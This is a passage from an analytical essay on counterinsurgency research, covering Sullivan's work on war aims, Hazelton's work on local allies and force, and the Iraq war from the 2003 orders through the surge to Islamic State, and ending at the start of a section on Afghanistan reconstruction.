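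But the divisions faced different people. The 4th Infantry had Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many of his generals lived. The 101st's area included Kurds, who had fought Saddam and mostly welcomed the Americans, and it had 70,000 Kurdish fighters. These differences could account for much of the gap in attacks. Sharqat is better evidence because it was a single city, but the evidence from there is one mayor's opinion. Much of the comparison relies on the 101st's own records and on interviews with only 25 soldiers and marines, and Wilson had himself been a division's chief of plans in Iraq. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

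The 101st also had 161 helicopters to the 4th Infantry's 96, so the more successful division was the more mechanised one by the measure that gave the most striking statistical result. Perhaps helicopters do little harm if soldiers get out of them and walk, but then what matters is how soldiers use machines rather than how many they have. The fall in violence in Iraq in 2007 also suggests this, since the American army there had changed its methods much more than its vehicles.

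More recent work questions whether vehicles are bad for civilians. Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, suggest that they may help soldiers hold back. Soldiers behind armour can take longer to decide whether an approaching car is dangerous, and a vehicle's gun may be more accurate than a frightened foot patrol's weapons. The data, described in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, follow American units month by month in each Iraqi district from 2004 to 2008. Mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. The difference matters because ground forces, not aircraft, were responsible for 62 per cent of the incidents in which the coalition side harmed civilians.

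Both findings could be right. A mechanised unit might shoot fewer bystanders but learn less about the neighbourhood, so it could drive fewer people to join the insurgency and also catch fewer insurgents. But Lyall and Wilson argued that mechanised forces fuel insurgencies by using force indiscriminately, and this part of their explanation looks weaker if forces on foot harmed more civilians.

The 101st lost two and a half times as many soldiers as the 4th Infantry, which shows why armies keep buying armour anyway. If soldiers have to walk among people to get information, a country that wants to keep its casualties low will get less of it. This fits Caverley's argument about machines.

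### What the strong side wanted

Patricia Sullivan, an American political scientist, examined what the stronger side was trying to achieve in all 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The major powers failed to achieve their objectives in 39 per cent of them, according to the University of Georgia press release *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*.

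She arranged the objectives on a scale from brute-force aims, which an army can achieve by itself, to coercive aims, which need the opponent or the population to comply. Seizing territory and overthrowing a government are brute-force aims. Getting the people of a province to support a new government is a coercive aim, because many of them have to decide to support it.

According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary of her research, interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those with coercive aims lasted 36 months on average, and the strong side achieved its main political objective in fewer than half.

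Sullivan's explanation is that strong states usually stop fighting because they decide that victory isn't worth the lives and money it would take, not because they are unable to go on. When the aim is to take something, the amount needed depends mostly on the two sides' military strength, which a government can estimate before it starts. When the aim requires the other side's compliance, the amount also depends on how much suffering that side will accept. Governments often misjudge this, as Johnson's did with Hanoi, which makes them more likely to start wars that they later abandon.

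This fits the endurance model and improves on it by explaining when the weak side's greater willingness to suffer should matter. Iraq's army in Kuwait in 1991 may have been determined, but the United States aimed to remove it, and determination could do little to stop that.

Sullivan's model combined the aim with other information, including the kind of opponent and whether either side had allies. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 per cent chance in the 1991 Gulf War. For Iraq after 2003, it gave the United States almost a 70 per cent chance of removing Saddam's government, but just under a 26 per cent chance of keeping a new government in power without the population's support. The army and the country were the same in both estimates, so most of the difference came from the aim.

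The model gave the correct outcome for 80 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 61 per cent for simply predicting success every time. The Soviet and Gulf War figures describe wars that had already ended, but the Iraq estimate was a forecast, since Sullivan published it during the war.

The effect of a power's aim is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of opponent it fights. Powers with brute-force aims have often fought regular armies, which are easier to find, while powers that wanted to keep a government in place have often fought guerrillas. Sullivan's model includes both factors, but with 122 cases it can only partly separate them. Governments also change their aims during a war, and a researcher who knows how the war ended might describe a failed aim as more ambitious than it was.

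Even so, the distinction is useful because a government can apply it before fighting starts. The American aim in Vietnam required compliance from Hanoi, which had to give up the South, and from enough South Vietnamese to keep the Saigon government going. By Sullivan's reasoning, that aim was unlikely to be achieved from the beginning, however well the Army fought.

### Local allies

The nineteenth-century empires also seem to have had coercive aims. They wanted people to obey foreign governors and pay them taxes, and they often succeeded with very small garrisons. The political scientist Paul MacDonald argues that they did so mainly by finding local collaborators, and that their better weapons mattered less than people usually think.

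A chief who sided with the British or French brought soldiers who cost little and knew the country. He could tell his new allies who was hiding in which village, and he could govern the place afterwards. An empire that used existing rivalries could rule without persuading the whole population that its rule was legitimate, as long as enough people preferred it to their local enemies.

Much of colonial history fits this pattern. Most of Kitchener's men at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese, and France had long held Indochina with a small, locally based army. Lyall and Wilson also mention that foraging armies were good at dividing insurgents and widely recruited local troops to fight them. Some of the effect they attribute to foraging may come from these local allies.

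The effects of weapons and local allies are difficult to separate, though. Kitchener's Sudanese battalions fought alongside machine guns and artillery, and a local ruler is more likely to join a foreign army that he expects to win. European technology may therefore be part of the reason empires gained collaborators. If so, it worked by leading people to take the empire's side, and the same weapons might achieve much less where people expect the foreigners to leave.

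The 101st faced this problem on a small scale. Its officers noticed that Iraqis gave them less information as the division's tour neared its end. The informants did not yet trust its replacements and cut their ties for fear of exposure. An empire that had held a place for fifty years and seemed likely to stay could offer its collaborators much more security than a division on a twelve-month tour.

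The spread of nationalism probably also made collaboration more shameful and more dangerous. This would explain why occupation clearly hurt a state's chances after the First World War but not before.

### Insurgencies that force defeated

Some insurgencies have lost to governments that did very little to win people over. The clearest recent example is Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers fought from 1983 for a separate state in the north and east of the island. In May 2009 the army destroyed them and killed their leader, and the insurgency has not returned. A United Nations panel later concluded that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the last months of the war.

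Sri Lanka shows that an extremely brutal campaign can end an insurgency despite the backlash it provokes. But the Tigers were easier to defeat than the Viet Cong for several reasons. They were defending territory with a regular force, so the army could find them. Their eastern commander had broken with them in 2004 and taken many fighters with him. The Sri Lankan government was also fighting in its own country, so its public could not pressure it to bring the army home.

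Lyall's study of Chechnya is more precise. Russian troops shelled villages there between 2000 and 2005, often with little regard to whether insurgents were present. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled and compared how insurgent attacks changed in each. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

This is nearly the opposite of what Dell and Querubin found in South Vietnam. Neither result looks like a simple mistake, so the number of recruits that violence provokes probably varies between wars. People in a small territory full of Russian troops may have been angry but had few chances to act on it, whereas South Vietnamese villagers could join a large, state-backed organisation. Lyall's study measured attacks rather than support for Russia, so the shelling may have frightened people without changing their minds.

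Local allies mattered in Chechnya too. In another study, Lyall looked at sweeps, in which troops surrounded a village and searched it for insurgents. After sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens, attacks fell by about 40 per cent compared with similar sweeps by Russians alone. The Chechen units knew the families and could make more believable threats against particular people. Russia had found Chechens who would fight for it and later govern Chechnya, something the Soviet Union never securely achieved with local allies in Afghanistan.

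Jacqueline Hazelton's *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) draws a general argument from cases like these. She examined campaigns often cited as models of good counterinsurgency, including Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman and El Salvador. In her account, the governments made deals with rival elites, such as warlords or politicians, who then helped them or stopped causing trouble. They also used force to control civilians and cut the insurgents off from food and recruits, and then wore the insurgents down. They did not win by reforming themselves and earning popular support.

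If Hazelton is right, a client government needs the cooperation of a fairly small number of powerful people and enough force to deal with everyone else, but it may not need broad legitimacy to survive. That is a lower standard than the Americans set themselves in South Vietnam, and closer to how the colonial empires worked.

Hazelton's cases are mostly successes, so they cannot show how often the same methods fail. France moved huge numbers of Algerians into guarded camps and the Soviet Union emptied much of the Afghan countryside, and both left anyway. She also defines success as defeating the insurgency, not as establishing a decent or stable government. But many supporters of the gentler approach also start from famous victories and look for what the winners did, so their evidence has the same selection problem. Hazelton at least shows that kindness mattered less to those victories than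 its supporters had thought.

### The wars that nobody fought

All these counts leave out disputes in which the weak side gave in without a fight. A small state that expects to be crushed has good reason to accept the strong side's demands. The wars that do happen are therefore unusually likely to involve opponents with some way of holding out, so the strong side's record in them understates how useful its power is.

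This alone could produce a decline. Suppose that a great power has 100 disputes with weak opponents and would win 80 of them if they all came to war. If 50 of the 80 opponents who would lose give in at once, the power fights the other 50 opponents and beats 30, a success rate of 60 per cent. If 70 of the 80 give in at once a century later, it fights 30 wars and wins 10, a success rate of only 33 per cent, although it still gets its way in 80 disputes.

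Nobody has a good list of the disputes that ended without fighting, so it is hard to say how much this matters. Strong states also avoid some hopeless wars, which makes their record look better. The mix of wars has also changed for a simpler reason. Nineteenth-century empires fought many short wars to conquer places that had no modern army. By 1945 they had run out of such places, and conquest later became much less acceptable. These easy wars largely disappeared, while guerrilla wars to hold on to colonies or support weak governments continued.

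Lyall and Wilson, however, found only 105 insurgencies from before 1900 and think they must have missed some, especially where a state wiped out the insurgents along with their whole society. Nearly all of those would be state victories, so including them would make the decline in states' win rate steeper.

Changes in which wars get fought cannot explain the whole decline, because some of the same powers later found the same places much harder to hold. France had this difficulty in Indochina, where after 1946 it could no longer find enough Vietnamese who would reliably fight on its side.

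## Iraq, 2003–2017: a fast conquest and a long insurgency

In Iraq the United States won a conventional war in three weeks and then spent years fighting an insurgency. American and British troops invaded from Kuwait on 20 March 2003, and American tanks reached the centre of Baghdad on 9 April. About 140 Americans had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. Saddam Hussein's soldiers had mostly fought in the open or gone home.

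Bush wanted to overthrow Saddam, destroy his weapons of mass destruction and leave a democratic government behind. Saddam turned out to have no such weapons. In Sullivan's model, establishing a lasting government had a much lower chance of success than overthrowing Saddam because it was a coercive aim rather than a brute-force one.

### The orders of May 2003

The American diplomat Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation authority, issued two orders in May 2003 that turned many Iraqis against the new state. One barred senior members of Saddam's ruling Baath party from public jobs, and ordinary members from the top posts in ministries, hospitals and universities. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 30,000 to 100,000. Many had joined the party mainly because their careers depended on it.

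The other order dissolved the army. Nearly 400,000 soldiers lost their positions, and at first their pay, in a country full of unguarded weapons depots. After weeks of protests, Bremer agreed to pay most of them a monthly stipend.

Bremer argued in his defence that the army had already dissolved itself. Its conscripts, mostly Shia Muslims, had gone home and were unlikely to return to serve under mostly Sunni officers. Recalling those officers might also have turned Shia and Kurdish leaders against the Americans. These points are reasonable, but they don't explain why he publicly humiliated the soldiers before arranging to pay them, or why he cut short other Americans' talks with Iraqi officers about recalling some units.

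The Americans also had too few troops to keep order, according to the US Army's own history of the war. General Raymond Odierno, who commissioned it, thought the Army had spent its first years in Iraq relearning lessons because it had never written an operational history of Vietnam, according to Tufts Now's *A new Army analysis, co-authored by a Fletcher student, details U.S. military*.

Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, had dominated Saddam's state and had the most to lose. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, estimated that a district where everyone voted for Sunni parties would have about 15 times as many attacks on American and Iraqi forces as one where nobody did. The orders cannot explain all of this violence, since any elected government would have ended Sunni dominance, but they gave trained soldiers and administrators a personal reason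 to resist.

A war between Sunnis and Shia developed alongside the insurgency. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, a Sunni group led by the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, tried to provoke it by bombing Shia civilians. In February 2006 the group destroyed the golden dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra. Shia militias then drove Sunnis out of much of Baghdad, and by August more than 1,500 civilians were dying each month. The largest militia, the Jaish al-Mahdi, followed the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr and also fought the Americans. The invading forces had not faced any of these groups as organised opponents in 2003.

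### When civilians inform

American troops could destroy almost any group of insurgents they could find, but they usually needed someone to tell them where to look. Berman and colleagues built a theory of counterinsurgency around this fact. In their theory, insurgents choose how much violence to attempt, the government chooses how much to spend on services and security, and civilians then decide whether to inform on the insurgents.

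Let *v* be the harm that insurgent violence does to the community, *g* the value of the services the government provides, and *n* the strength of local feeling in favour of the insurgents. Let *r* be the risk that insurgents will punish informers. In a simplified version of the theory, people inform if:

*g* + *v* > *n* + *r*

The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | Reasons to inform (*g* + *v*) | Reasons to stay silent (*n* + *r*) | Result |
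|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Silence |
| The army repairs the water supply | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | People inform |
| The army repairs the water supply, then kills bystanders | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Silence |
| No repairs, but people can inform safely by phone | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | People inform |

Insurgents therefore have a reason to limit their violence, because too much of it will lead their neighbours to inform on them. In the recruitment balance, information mainly affects *k*, the number of fighters the army can remove. It helps only if the army can act on it, which the Americans usually could.

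### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested part of this theory with weekly data from all 104 Iraqi districts between February 2004 and February 2009. They combined records of 168,730 attacks on American, allied and Iraqi government forces with reports of civilian deaths that the group Iraq Body Count compiled from the media, hospitals and morgues.

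As with the bombing in Vietnam, the army may have used more force where it expected trouble. Condra and Shapiro therefore relied on the element of chance in who gets hit, such as whether someone is at a window when a stray round comes in. The number of attacks in a district was very similar from one week to the next (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians killed by the American-led coalition was almost unrelated to the number killed the week before (0.04). Condra and Shapiro then compared weeks in which districts had recently seen similar levels and trends of violence.

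Each civilian death the coalition caused was associated with 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, which corresponds to nearly one extra attack in an average-sized district. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. Attacks fell slightly after insurgents killed civilians, but in this comparison the fall could easily have been due to chance.

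The size of the effect is very uncertain. Condra and Shapiro also ran a simpler regression on week-to-week changes, which gave an increase of only about 0.003 attacks per 100,000 people for each death. Both methods gave an increase, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 60. The effect was confined to the more urban districts.

Shootings and roadside bombs increased after the deaths, while mortar and rocket attacks decreased. This pattern suggests that residents kept silent about the insurgents, and not only that angry neighbours joined them. Insurgents can fire a mortar from almost anywhere, but they have to plant a bomb where residents may see them. If the deaths had only produced more fighters, mortar attacks should have increased too.

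Shaver and Shapiro (2016) later tested the explanation directly in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, using newly declassified records of tips. Fewer tips came in after the coalition killed civilians, and more after insurgents did.

### Small aid projects

Between March 2003 and the end of 2007, the United States spent at least $29 billion rebuilding Iraq, with little obvious effect on the violence. Berman and colleagues looked mainly at about $3 billion that American officers could spend on local needs, mostly through the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP). This money paid for nearly 30,000 projects averaging $104,000 each.

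Districts with more of this spending had more attacks, because officers spent the money where the fighting was worst. Berman and colleagues therefore compared changes in spending with changes in violence within each district, allowing for existing trends. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months, just under 3 per cent of the average for the whole war (58.6). From 2004 to 2006, the spending had no clear effect.

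Projects costing $50,000 or less reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. Officers could approve them with less paperwork, so the small projects may have matched local needs better. Other reconstruction spending was about six times as large but did not reduce violence.

The result is harder to interpret because much else changed in 2007. Berman and colleagues got similar results when they left out Baghdad or every district that received extra troops. But the Americans also used CERP money to pay Sunni fighters who changed sides that year, so some of the apparent benefit of aid projects could come from those payments or from the local truces that went with them.

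### Mobile phones

Insurgents could use mobile phones to coordinate ambushes and set off bombs, but civilians could also use them to inform on insurgents without meeting a soldier. Saddam had allowed few people to have one, and at the start of 2004 less than a tenth of the population lived within range of a network.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, used the locations and opening dates of 2,416 phone towers from Zain, Iraq's largest operator. Companies chose where to expand on commercial grounds, and construction often depended on how quickly they could settle disputes over who owned a site, so the month a tower opened was partly luck. In the strictest comparison, a typical increase in a district's towers led to about 10 per cent fewer attacks the next month, although this estimate is only marginally statistically significant.

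Shapiro and Weidmann also compared towers that brought coverage to places with little or none with towers that only added capacity to an existing network. If phone companies had simply built where they correctly predicted that violence would fall, it should have fallen around both types. Over the following four months, attacks fell by roughly 40 per cent around towers that brought substantial new coverage, compared with the trend around the others. Roadside bombings fell most clearly, even though phones had given insurgents new ways to detonate bombs.

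The Americans could also listen to calls and track phones, which would help them find senior insurgents over a wide area. Shapiro and Weidmann think tips were more important, because attacks decreased near the new towers and the effect was largest in Sunni districts, where informers had the most to fear. The evidence for this is indirect because records of intercepted calls are secret.

Iraqi insurgents seem to have thought that phones helped them. They spared the phone network when they attacked water and electricity supplies, and threatened companies that were slow to build towers. The Taliban forced Afghan companies to switch off towers at night and destroyed some of them. In Africa, new coverage has been associated with slightly more armed conflict, perhaps because many governments there could do little with tips. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, explain these differences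 by two competing effects: phones help rebels organise, but they also help civilians inform on them. Phones reduced violence in Iraq largely because many people already had information for the Americans and could now pass it on safely.

### Raids every night

American special operations forces tried to depend less on volunteers by using each raid to find the next target. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the main task force from 2003 to 2008, found that captured documents and phones often sat unexamined for weeks, by which time the people they identified had moved. Schroden (2026) notes in *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?* that American intelligence officers and special operations forces had not routinely worked together before 2001.

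McChrystal put analysts from several agencies in the same building as the people who planned the raids. They used informers, intercepted calls and drones to find a suspect and confirm where he was. Soldiers then captured or killed him, questioned anyone they found and copied the contents of phones and computers. Analysts sometimes identified another target quickly enough for a second raid the same night. By McChrystal's count, the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

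The raids did great damage to al-Qaeda in Iraq. In June 2006 an American air strike killed Zarqawi, after the task force found him partly by tracking phones. But the violence got worse for months afterwards, and August 2006, the month of the 300 raids, was one of the bloodiest of the war up to then. Al-Qaeda in Iraq replaced its leaders, and the raids did nothing to settle how Sunnis and Shias would share power.

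The violence might have been worse without the raids. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that secret operations like these were a main reason violence later fell. The usual data cannot confirm or refute this, because the coalition's records of attacks omit raids in which nobody fired back. A successful raid of this kind affects the records only by reducing the number of later attacks.

### Why violence fell in 2007

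In January 2007 Bush announced that he was sending about 30,000 more soldiers, a reinforcement known as the surge, and put Petraeus in command. Petraeus moved troops out of large bases into small posts among the population and told them to patrol on foot and protect civilians. By the end of the year the violence had fallen enormously:

| | May 2007 | December 2007 | Monthly average, June 2008 to June 2011 |
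|---|---|---|---|
| American military deaths | 126 | 23 | fewer than 11 |
| Civilian deaths | more than 1,700 | about 500 | about 200 |

Many people credited the surge with reducing the violence. Others credited the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, starting in Anbar province in late 2006. The Americans paid these fighters, called the Sons of Iraq, $300 a month each, and about 100,000 had joined by the end of 2007. Some observers thought the killing had subsided because Sunnis and Shias no longer lived in the same neighbourhoods.

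In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro compared these explanations using records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 officers who served in Iraq between 2006 and 2008.

They found little support for the idea that sectarian separation ended the violence. For most of 2006, there were more insurgent attacks in Sunni districts, where few people of other sects lived, than in mixed ones. In Baghdad, the Jaish al-Mahdi used the mixed neighbourhoods it had cleared as bases for attacking Sunni areas next door. By mid-2007 the militia had taken perhaps half of a large Sunni area in the centre that had held more than 1.5 million people, and it had still not taken the rest when the killing declined.

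The Awakening probably could not have spread without American protection. Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times between 2004 and early 2006. In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq, but the Americans could spare only a dozen soldiers to work with the tribe, and the alliance collapsed after many tribesmen died. Seventeen tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council in late 2005 and sent their men to join the police. Al-Qaeda in Iraq killed 70 people by bombing a recruiting drive, and it also killed nearly half of the elders. The council broke up within weeks.

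Biddle and colleagues tested whether the surge could have worked without the Awakening. In 38 areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had started work, they compared how fast violence was changing in the three months before and after that date. If extra troops and better methods had been enough, violence should already have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq started.

Violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq started in 24 of the 38 areas. As a share of violence in each area's worst month, the average decline grew from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points a month. Over the surge's roughly one year, the slower rate would have cut violence by about 30 points and the faster rate by about 70. In areas where the Sons of Iraq started before August 2007, when the fighting was generally heaviest, violence had been rising and then fell by more than 8 points a month.

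The surge raised the total number of coalition and Iraqi forces by less than 15 per cent, so numbers alone are unlikely to have been decisive. But former insurgents could tell the Americans who the remaining insurgents were and where they hid their bombs, which greatly reduced the identification problem. With fewer Sunni attacks to deal with, American troops could also confront the Shia militias. Shia residents now needed the militias' protection less and were tired of their crimes, and Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007. Biddle and colleagues conclude that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary and made each other more effective.

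This is the best explanation available, but the test of the 38 areas is not very strong. Tossing a coin for each area would produce 24 or more heads about 7 per cent of the time. Violence was also falling across most of Iraq in the second half of 2007, so it would have fallen faster after many mid-2007 dates than before them. The four failed attempts are good evidence that defectors needed protection, but they cannot establish that protecting them required 30,000 more troops.

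Minkov and Tikuisis use the same kind of incident data in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* to argue that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Attacks in Anbar began to fall in the second half of 2006, which fits their view. Biddle and colleagues can answer that Colonel Sean MacFarland was already using similar methods around Ramadi, Anbar's capital, when the Awakening began there. That supports the case for Petraeus's methods more than the case for additional troops.

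### The return as Islamic State

Bush had hoped that better security would give Iraqi politicians time to reach a settlement, but the Sons of Iraq had made their bargain with the Americans and never fully trusted the Shia-led government in Baghdad. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government gradually took over paying them, gave permanent jobs to only some and arrested several of their leaders. Talks on keeping a smaller American force in Iraq failed, and the last troops left in December 2011 under an agreement Bush had signed in 2008. The next day, the Iraqi government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president.

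Middle East Forum's *Iraq Political Lessons* describes Iraq drifting towards authoritarian rule under Maliki while violence returned to levels not seen for years. The civil war in neighbouring Syria helped al-Qaeda in Iraq recover, and several of the group's senior commanders were former officers of Saddam's army. According to the Washington Institute, by January 2014 the group could fight almost like a conventional army and had seized parts of Ramadi and Fallujah.

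In June 2014 the group, now calling itself Islamic State, took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. At most a few thousand fighters routed a much larger Iraqi army that the United States had spent billions of dollars training and equipping. Later that year the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that the army had been paying 50,000 soldiers who did not exist or did not turn up, a problem South Vietnam's army had also had.

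Defenders of the surge, such as Collins (2013) in *The Surge Revisited*, see it as a highly successful response to a desperate situation and believe that Maliki and the American withdrawal wasted its gains. A remaining American force might have restrained Maliki and would probably have noticed how weak the Iraqi army had become. But American officials had failed to get him to treat Sunnis fairly when they had more than 100,000 troops in the country, so a few thousand might not have changed much. As in South Vietnam after 1968, the improvement depended on an ally whose interests differed from America's.

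Islamic State was easier to attack than the insurgency it had grown out of, because it governed cities and defended them. Iraqi troops, Kurdish forces and Shia militias did most of the ground fighting, with support from American aircraft and advisers. They retook Mosul in July 2017 after nine months of fighting that wrecked much of the city and killed thousands of civilians. Abadi declared victory that December. Retaking the cities was a brute-force aim, and the coalition achieved it with few American deaths. The surviving fighters went back to hiding and ambushes, but they have not held an Iraqi city since.

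### Failure or costly partial success

*The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (Godfroy, Zais and colleagues, 2019), the US Army's history of the war, concludes that "an emboldened and expansionist Iran appears to be the only victor". It is based partly on interviews with Bush, two defence secretaries and every commander of the war. According to a longer passage in Iraq Business News' *Iran "the only Victor" in Iraq War*, Iraq was at best too weak to counterbalance Iran, and at worst parts of its government were acting for Iranian interests. Military Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019) reports that publication was delayed for years, and that some people blamed worries about exposing the Army's embarrassing problems.

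The history describes Iran's position in 2018, which has since weakened. Iran's ally in Syria, Bashar al-Assad, fell in 2024, and in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran. But Iran has kept its influence in Iraq. In November 2025 Iraq held its sixth parliamentary election under the 2005 constitution. In January 2026 the main alliance of Shia parties, several of them close to Iran, nominated Maliki for prime minister again. President Donald Trump threatened to stop helping Iraq if Maliki returned to power. Militias with ties to Iran remain on the government payroll. The American-led coalition had agreed to end its mission by September 2026.

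The war can reasonably be called a costly partial success. Saddam's government never came back, and the state that replaced it has survived an insurgency, a civil war and the loss of a third of its territory. Its elections are competitive, although they are corrupt and militias influence them. South Vietnam, by contrast, fell about two years after the last American troops left. The Iraqi government asked American forces to return in 2014, but Iraqis did most of the fighting and suffered most of the deaths in saving the state.

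But nearly 4,500 Americans died, and Iraq Body Count recorded 59,245 civilian deaths between March 2003 and June 2009 in incidents that researchers could place in a particular district. The true total is certainly higher. Islamic State grew out of a group that the occupation had helped to create. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and the government that emerged was not the dependable American partner Bush had hoped for.

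Biddle and colleagues warned that the fall in violence did not necessarily make the war a success. Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues objected in their published reply, *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, that this wording implied the war was not necessarily a failure either. Judged by Bush's aims, the war was mostly a failure. The Iraqi state has lasted longer than many people expected in 2006 or 2014, but largely because Iraqi parties, militias and clerics, who had their own aims and often Iranian help, decided to defend it.

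## Afghanistan, 2001–2021: an army and a state that did not last

Unlike the Iraqi state, which survived its worst years, the state the United States helped build in Afghanistan fell before the last American troops had left. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began the war with the narrow aim of destroying the group and keeping terrorists from using Afghanistan as a haven. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had sheltered al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and would not hand him over. Small teams of CIA officers and special forces joined the Taliban's Afghan enemies and called in heavy bombers, and the Taliban lost Kabul that November. According to New Lines Magazine's *How America Lost Afghanistan*, this quick success led American officials to believe that the Taliban would be easy to defeat.

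The aim soon grew. In April 2002 Bush called for an Afghan version of the Marshall Plan, which had helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. In December Congress passed a law calling for a democratic government that was "broad-based, multi-ethnic, gender-sensitive, and fully representative". Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to oversee the spending, and SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the plan. If the Afghan government provided security, courts, roads and schools, Afghans would come to see it as legitimate and stop supporting the Taliban, and al-Qaeda would have nowhere to return to. Most of this plan depended on what millions of Afghans decided to do, whereas killing al-Qaeda's leaders needed nobody's consent.

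In *America's Slow-Motion Failure in Afghanistan*, Malkasian calls the next four years deceptively peaceful. The United States had about 8,000 troops in the country in 2002 and 20,000 by the end of 2005. Only a tenth of American deaths in the war came in that period. The United States meant to leave eventually but had no clear plan for doing so beyond killing or capturing al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders.

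### How the Taliban came back

The Taliban had no seat at the conference in Bonn in December 2001, where other Afghan factions agreed on a new government. American officials treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda as one enemy. *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (2023), a Tufts University working paper, calls this the most damaging assumption behind American policy, because al-Qaeda wanted a base for attacking the West, while the Taliban cared mainly about Afghanistan.

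The Americans and their allies often relied on Afghan strongmen to identify the remaining Taliban. Nick Carter, a British general who served several tours in the country, recalled that Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar province, "made us flatten a whole load of people he wanted to get rid of". Sherzai had called them all Taliban, and the foreigners had believed him. Carter thought this drove people into the insurgency. Tips from local people had done much to solve the identification problem in Iraq, but a foreign army that cannot check what its allies say may end up fighting their feuds.

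Some strongmen did keep order. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar whom many people accused of torture and murder, provided what the American general Dan Bolger called "absolute security", because he killed anyone who crossed him. This roughly fits Hazelton's view that governments defeat insurgents through force and deals with powerful men. But this order depended heavily on Raziq himself, and the Taliban assassinated him in 2018.

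The Taliban's leaders and many of their fighters also crossed into Pakistan, where they could recover out of reach of American ground troops. Parts of Pakistan's army and intelligence service helped them, largely because they wanted a friendly government in Kabul and feared Indian influence there. Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, notes that Pakistan was also one of the 15 largest recipients of American military aid between 1980 and 2009. For much of the war, most supplies for the American force came through Pakistan, so the United States could not easily break with it.

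As the Taliban recovered, the United States sent much more money and raised its troop numbers to about 100,000 in 2010 and 2011.

### What $148 billion bought

By June 2025 Congress had appropriated $148.2 billion for rebuilding Afghanistan, of which it had provided $144.7 billion by mid-2021. About 60 per cent was for security, mostly to pay, train and equip the Afghan army and police. American military operations cost another $763 billion. In the programmes and investigations it examined, SIGAR found between $26 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse, including these examples:

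| Spending | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting the drug trade | $7.3 billion | Afghanistan still produced more than 90% of the world's opium in 2018 |
| Stabilising areas retaken from the Taliban | $4.7 billion | Failed to build local government, and often worsened conflict and corruption |
| Twenty transport aircraft | $486 million | Barely flew; 16 of them brought in $32,000 as scrap |
| A power plant | $335 million | Ran at less than 1% of its capacity |

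Fraud made up about 2 per cent of the total. Most of the loss was waste, which includes money officials spent legally on things that did not work. The total therefore depends partly on SIGAR's judgement of which programmes failed, and it omits anything SIGAR did not examine.

Much of the construction was useful, but building hospitals proved much easier than making people loyal to the government that opened them. In late 2024 inspectors visited 90 civilian facilities, such as roads, schools and hospitals, and found 78 of them working as the Americans had intended, though now under Taliban rule.

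Officials assumed that a stronger economy would keep young men out of the insurgency. Income per person rose from $117 in 2001 to $669 in 2012, but mostly because of foreign spending. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020), a randomised trial with 2,597 young people at risk of joining the fighting in Kandahar, found that job training improved livelihoods only modestly. As late as 2020 the Afghan government received about $8.6 billion from donors and raised only $2.28 billion itself, so even without corruption it could not have paid for the army the Americans had designed.

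The pressure to spend quickly made this worse. In 2009 the Pentagon began calling money a "weapons system", and superiors often judged commanders by how much they had spent. As with the body count in Vietnam, they measured effort and assumed it was working. Elections also did little for the government's legitimacy. Only about a tenth of eligible voters voted in the 2019 presidential election, and the two leading candidates then held rival inaugurations.

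### Why a ruler might want a weak army

Corrupt officials can weaken a client's army, but Biddle argues that the client's leaders often have good reasons to keep it weak. He treats military aid as a problem of delegation, like hiring a carpenter. The homeowner wants hard work at a low price, the carpenter wants the opposite, and only the carpenter knows how hard he is working. Similarly, the United States pays a client's army to fight so that it can send fewer American soldiers.

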